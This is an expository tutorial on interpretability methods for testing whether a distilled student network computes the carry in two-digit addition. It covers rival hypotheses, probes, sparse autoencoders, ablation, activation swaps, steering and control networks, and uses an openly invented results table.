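Swapping an internal state into 27 + 35 is one of several ways to test whether a distilled student carries. It makes sense to start with the least demanding tests. Several of the tests give nearly the same result for a student that carries and one that doesn't, so it helps to run every test on one student of each kind.

### Name the variable and a rival

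The first student adds as children learn to at school, so its intermediate variable is the carry.

The rival explanation has to be specific enough to predict the student's wrong answers. "It matches patterns" is too vague. A better candidate is that the student has stored the sums it trained on. It would then look up the units digit in a table of 100 digit pairs and copy the tens digit from the most similar stored sum. For 27 + 35, it might look up 2 as the units digit for 7 + 5, copy the 6 from 27 + 34 = 61, and answer 62.

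On new sums, this second student would get the tens digit right about nine times out of ten. This is because the most similar sum it remembers usually has an answer one higher or one lower than the correct one, and a difference of one changes the tens digit only when it crosses a multiple of ten.

The table gives invented results for the two students.

| Test (all results invented) | Student that carries | Student that remembers sums |
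|---|---|---|
| Right on randomly withheld sums | 99% | 90% |
| Right on sums where the two methods disagree | 98% | 2% |
| A probe predicts the carry | 99% | 98% |
| Right after zeroing the MLP where the probe works best | 24% | 21% |
| Swap from a sum without a carry lowers the answer by 10 | 92% | 1% |
| Swap from a sum with a carry leaves the answer unchanged | 97% | 98% |
| Steering at normal strength raises the answer by 10 | 90% | 2% |
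| Steering at ten times that strength changes the answer | 100% | 99% |

### Test sums on which the two methods disagree

Suppose the researcher withholds 27 + 32 = 59 from training, along with 26 + 32 and 27 + 31, which both make 58, but keeps 28 + 32 and 27 + 33, which both make 60. A student that remembers sums will take the tens digit, 6, from one of the sums it saw and answer 69 instead of 59. The researcher has to withhold each sum in both orders, since 32 + 27 has the same answer as 27 + 32. The teacher should not have trained on the withheld sums either, because a student can recover memorised answers from the teacher's soft labels.

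The test should also include sums where the rival method's answer is too low. For example, if the only sums the student has learned near 27 + 33 make 59, the rival method gives 50 instead of 60. Without such sums, a student that generally tends to give smaller answers would do well.

A high score rules out this rival explanation but not all the others. The wrong answers can suggest what to try next. If they are mostly 69s and 50s, the student probably does rely on remembered sums, whereas scattered errors suggest another cause.

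### Look for the carry inside the student

The probe does almost equally well on both students because it can do the addition itself. A linear probe gives each direction a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the student's state at the "=" holds only the two units digits, with a separate direction for each digit. The probe can give the direction for 7 a weight of 7, the direction for 5 a weight of 5 and so on, then predict a carry whenever the total exceeds 9.5. For 27 + 35 the total is 12, so it predicts a carry.

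Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to catch probes that learn the task themselves. As Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?*, these check whether a probe's accuracy drops when the labels are arbitrary. In this example, the probe would pass the check even if it computed the carry itself. It has about 20 weights, one for each digit in each position, which is enough to fit the carry exactly but too few to fit arbitrary labels for 100 digit pairs. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the student is a better check, since random weights may also pass the digits along. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be. It is safest to use a probe only to suggest a direction for the later tests.

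Sparse autoencoders need a similar check against models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied them to Pythia, a family of open language models, and to copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge which words activated that feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. Scores fell to near chance only when every word got a new random vector each time it appeared. This is possibly because text consists of distinct, recurring items, and random weights preserve much of that structure. If so, an untrained adder might also have a clear feature for numbers that end in 7.

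Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features in random networks responded mostly to one token or a few, even in late layers, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. They also cite a study of chess transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. Judged by the range of inputs it responds to, a feature that is active on all 45 digit pairs that carry, and on no others, would be more convincing than a feature for a single digit.

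The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of an image model and paired features from different runs that pointed in similar directions. Li removed each member of a pair separately and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Across three combinations of model, layer and autoencoder size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matching is meaningful. Still, a feature from one run may have no equivalent in the next. For the adder, the researcher could train several autoencoders and keep a carry feature only if removing its counterparts changes the same answers.

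### Remove components, alone and together

Zeroing the MLP where the probe works best ruins both students, because that MLP also handles the digits.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a more misleading case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The model had to choose a country's capital from two options, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, which is good evidence by the usual standard. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activity hardly changed between questions, so there was no sign that they held information about a particular city.

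An adder could have neurons like these, active on every sum and needed to give any number as an answer. The remedy is to replace a component's value with its value from another sum, chosen by whether that sum carries. If the adder still gets 27 + 35 right with values from sums that carry, but gets it wrong with values from sums that don't, the component has something to do with carrying.

Ablation can also make an important component look useless. Suppose the student stores the carry in two places and needs only one. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the tens wrong. Yavuz cites two versions of this in language models: backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones, and the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. Researchers can find such copies by removing components in combination, as Yavuz did for all 4,096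 combinations of twelve candidates.

### Swap states and count the predicted answers

If the student carries, copying the state from 41 + 34 into 27 + 35 should change the answer from 62 to 52. In the table, such swaps lower the answer by 10 in 92% of cases for the first student and 1% for the second. Copying the state from another sum with a carry should leave the answer at 62, but that result is weak evidence by itself, because copying a state the student never uses also changes nothing.

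These results are much stronger evidence than the probe, but a swap along a single direction can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, which reaches it only through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. We can still change the output by editing the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂. If we copy the state along this direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 3, the hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This is the output a successful swap should give, yet the network never uses this direction to pass on its input.

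Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 on the task of naming a gift's recipient. Swapping along a direction they had trained in one MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the MLP's whole state increased it by 8%. To detect such cases, they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, like h₁ in the toy network, and repeated the swap with the rest. The reduction shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, it shrank only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

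In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the test can reject good ones. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the objection, since rotating its hidden layer makes the false direction the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in their real examples such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

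Tanyel and Ayvaz add a useful measurement, though it doesn't settle that argument. They copy the whole state at the same place, which requires no training, and compare its effect with that of the single direction. At one word in film reviews given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to produce the other review's answer moved the output 8.5 times as far as the whole state did. They trace most such excesses to training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. An untrained direction, the difference between the average states of two groups of inputs, had about 0.88 times the effect of the whole state across most of their tasks. To get such a direction for the adder, the researcher could subtract the average state over sums without a carry from the average over sums with one.

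A suitable source for this comparison is 21 + 31 = 52, which has the same tens digits as 27 + 35 and an answer that also ends in 2, but no carry. Copying the whole state from it should also move the answer from 62 towards 52. If the carry direction moves the answer much further, or moves it at a place where the whole state has no effect, the direction may have opened a route that the student does not normally use. This pair cannot show what the direction holds, because 52 is also the source's own answer, so the swap from 41 + 34 is still necessary. Comparing the sizes of the effects would also fail to detect the toy network's false direction, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

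*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related danger, that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Researchers can test for this by running the same search for a direction through which the tens digits control the carry. No such direction should exist, so if the search finds one, its success with the units digits means little.

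### Steer at strengths that occur in real sums

The researcher can measure how strongly the carry direction is active on sums that carry, then set it to that level on 21 + 34. The first student should answer 65 instead of 55. At ten times that strength, both students change their answers almost every time, because such a large push takes them far outside their normal states.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered features in a chat model at twice their highest recorded activation to make the effects easy to see. That is a reasonable way to find out what a feature can do, but weak evidence of what it does in ordinary use.

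A failure to steer is also ambiguous because it can result from choosing the wrong feature or the wrong strength. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that influence the output. In Gemma 2, a feature for the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. A feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair at the right strength and endless repetition of "hair" at a higher one. Selecting features by their measured effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

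That selection method would probably reject a carry feature. It looks for features that make particular words more likely, but the answer a carry makes more likely depends on the sum, such as 62 in one and 84 in another. Many features in the middle layers scored low as both detectors and drivers, and Arad and colleagues take this as a sign that they play intermediate roles. To test a carry feature, the researcher should count how many answers rise by exactly 10.

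### Ask what else would fit

A student that passes these tests may fit another description of how it computes its answers equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found several circuits in small networks that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms passed every swap test, and one algorithm could match several parts of a network.

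Yavuz found something similar in pretrained models with one to two billion parameters. On two-step questions, copying in the values of 12 neurons from the first step often made the model prefer that step's answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar" in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of those neurons could each produce the change. It was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer.

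If two groups of neurons each hold the carry, the student still carries, but the researcher can't claim that either group is the unique carry circuit. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found by different, defensible methods were not functionally interchangeable. It also cites earlier work in which scores for how well a circuit explains a model changed a lot with small details of the ablation. The researcher should therefore repeat the search with another kind of ablation and report both results. If there are two candidate algorithms, the researcher should look for sums where their predicted answers differ, as with the first rival.

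Sutter and colleagues showed that a very complicated map between network and algorithm can make swaps succeed even in an untrained network. They matched a simple algorithm for the gift-recipient task to Pythia models with random weights, and every swap gave the predicted name. Their proof shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a map learned from some examples will work on others. When they tested the maps on names not used in the fitting, the swaps mostly failed. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. To check for this problem, the researcher could fit the carry direction on sums with no 7 in the units place, then count how many swaps succeed on sums such as 27 + 35.

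Using only linear maps can mislead, because a student could store the carry in some other form and fail every swap. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information that way. If every linear swap fails, a more flexible map is worth trying, as long as the researcher tests it on digit pairs that weren't used to fit it.

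### Compare the student with its teacher

A researcher can run the same swaps on the student and its teacher to test whether they carry in the same way. However, both models can score high while using different methods. For 27 + 35, the teacher might store the full total of the units digits, 12, while the student stores only whether that total reaches ten.

A swap from 48 + 47 = 95 would separate these possibilities. Its units add up to 15, so a model that stores that total should output 65 after the swap, with a new units digit and the same carry. A model that stores only the carry should still output 62, and one that stores the finished answer should output 95. If the teacher's swaps fail mainly on sums over 100, and the student's fail on the same sums, that match is more convincing than similar overall scores.

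### Train the controls

To find out whether distillation gave the student its carry, the researcher has to run the same tests on other networks.

| Control | What it means if this network also carries |
|---|---|
| The same student and starting weights, trained on correct answers without the teacher | The student did not need the teacher |
| A student with random starting weights, trained by the same teacher | The student did not need inherited weights |
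| An untrained network | The test is finding something that training did not create |
| The same student, trained by a teacher known to add in another way | The student can learn to carry from a teacher that doesn't |

The first control needs the same sums and the same amount of training as the distilled student. Mason-Williams and colleagues' control, which replaces the teacher's probabilities with uniform ones, is also worth adding. If the distilled student learns to carry and neither control does, the teacher's particular probabilities made the difference.

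A failure of the second control is harder to interpret, because a student that starts from random weights may just need more data or longer training. The researcher should therefore keep training it until its accuracy stops improving. If the original student inherited its weights, the quickest check is to run the swaps on those weights before distillation.

Repeating a test on an untrained network checks the method more than the student. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an earlier benchmark study in which directions trained to have an effect had one even in a newly initialised model. If a carry direction works equally well in an untrained adder, it should not count as evidence that the student computes the carry.

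The fourth control works only if the teachers' different methods produce different probabilities. Suppose a second teacher adds 27 and 35 by rounding, as 30 + 32, but gives every answer the same probability as the carrying teacher does. Soft labels then train both students identically, so the teachers' methods cannot affect them. A teacher that carries might instead give a little probability to 52, reached by forgetting the carry, while one that rounds might give some to 65, reached by forgetting to take 3 off the 35. The researcher should check for such differences before training any students, then train several pairs, with the two students in each pair sharing the same starting weights. If students of the first teacher carry and students of the second round, the soft labels have passed on the method as well as the answers. If all of them carry, the task or the starting weights probably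 favour carrying whatever the teacher does.
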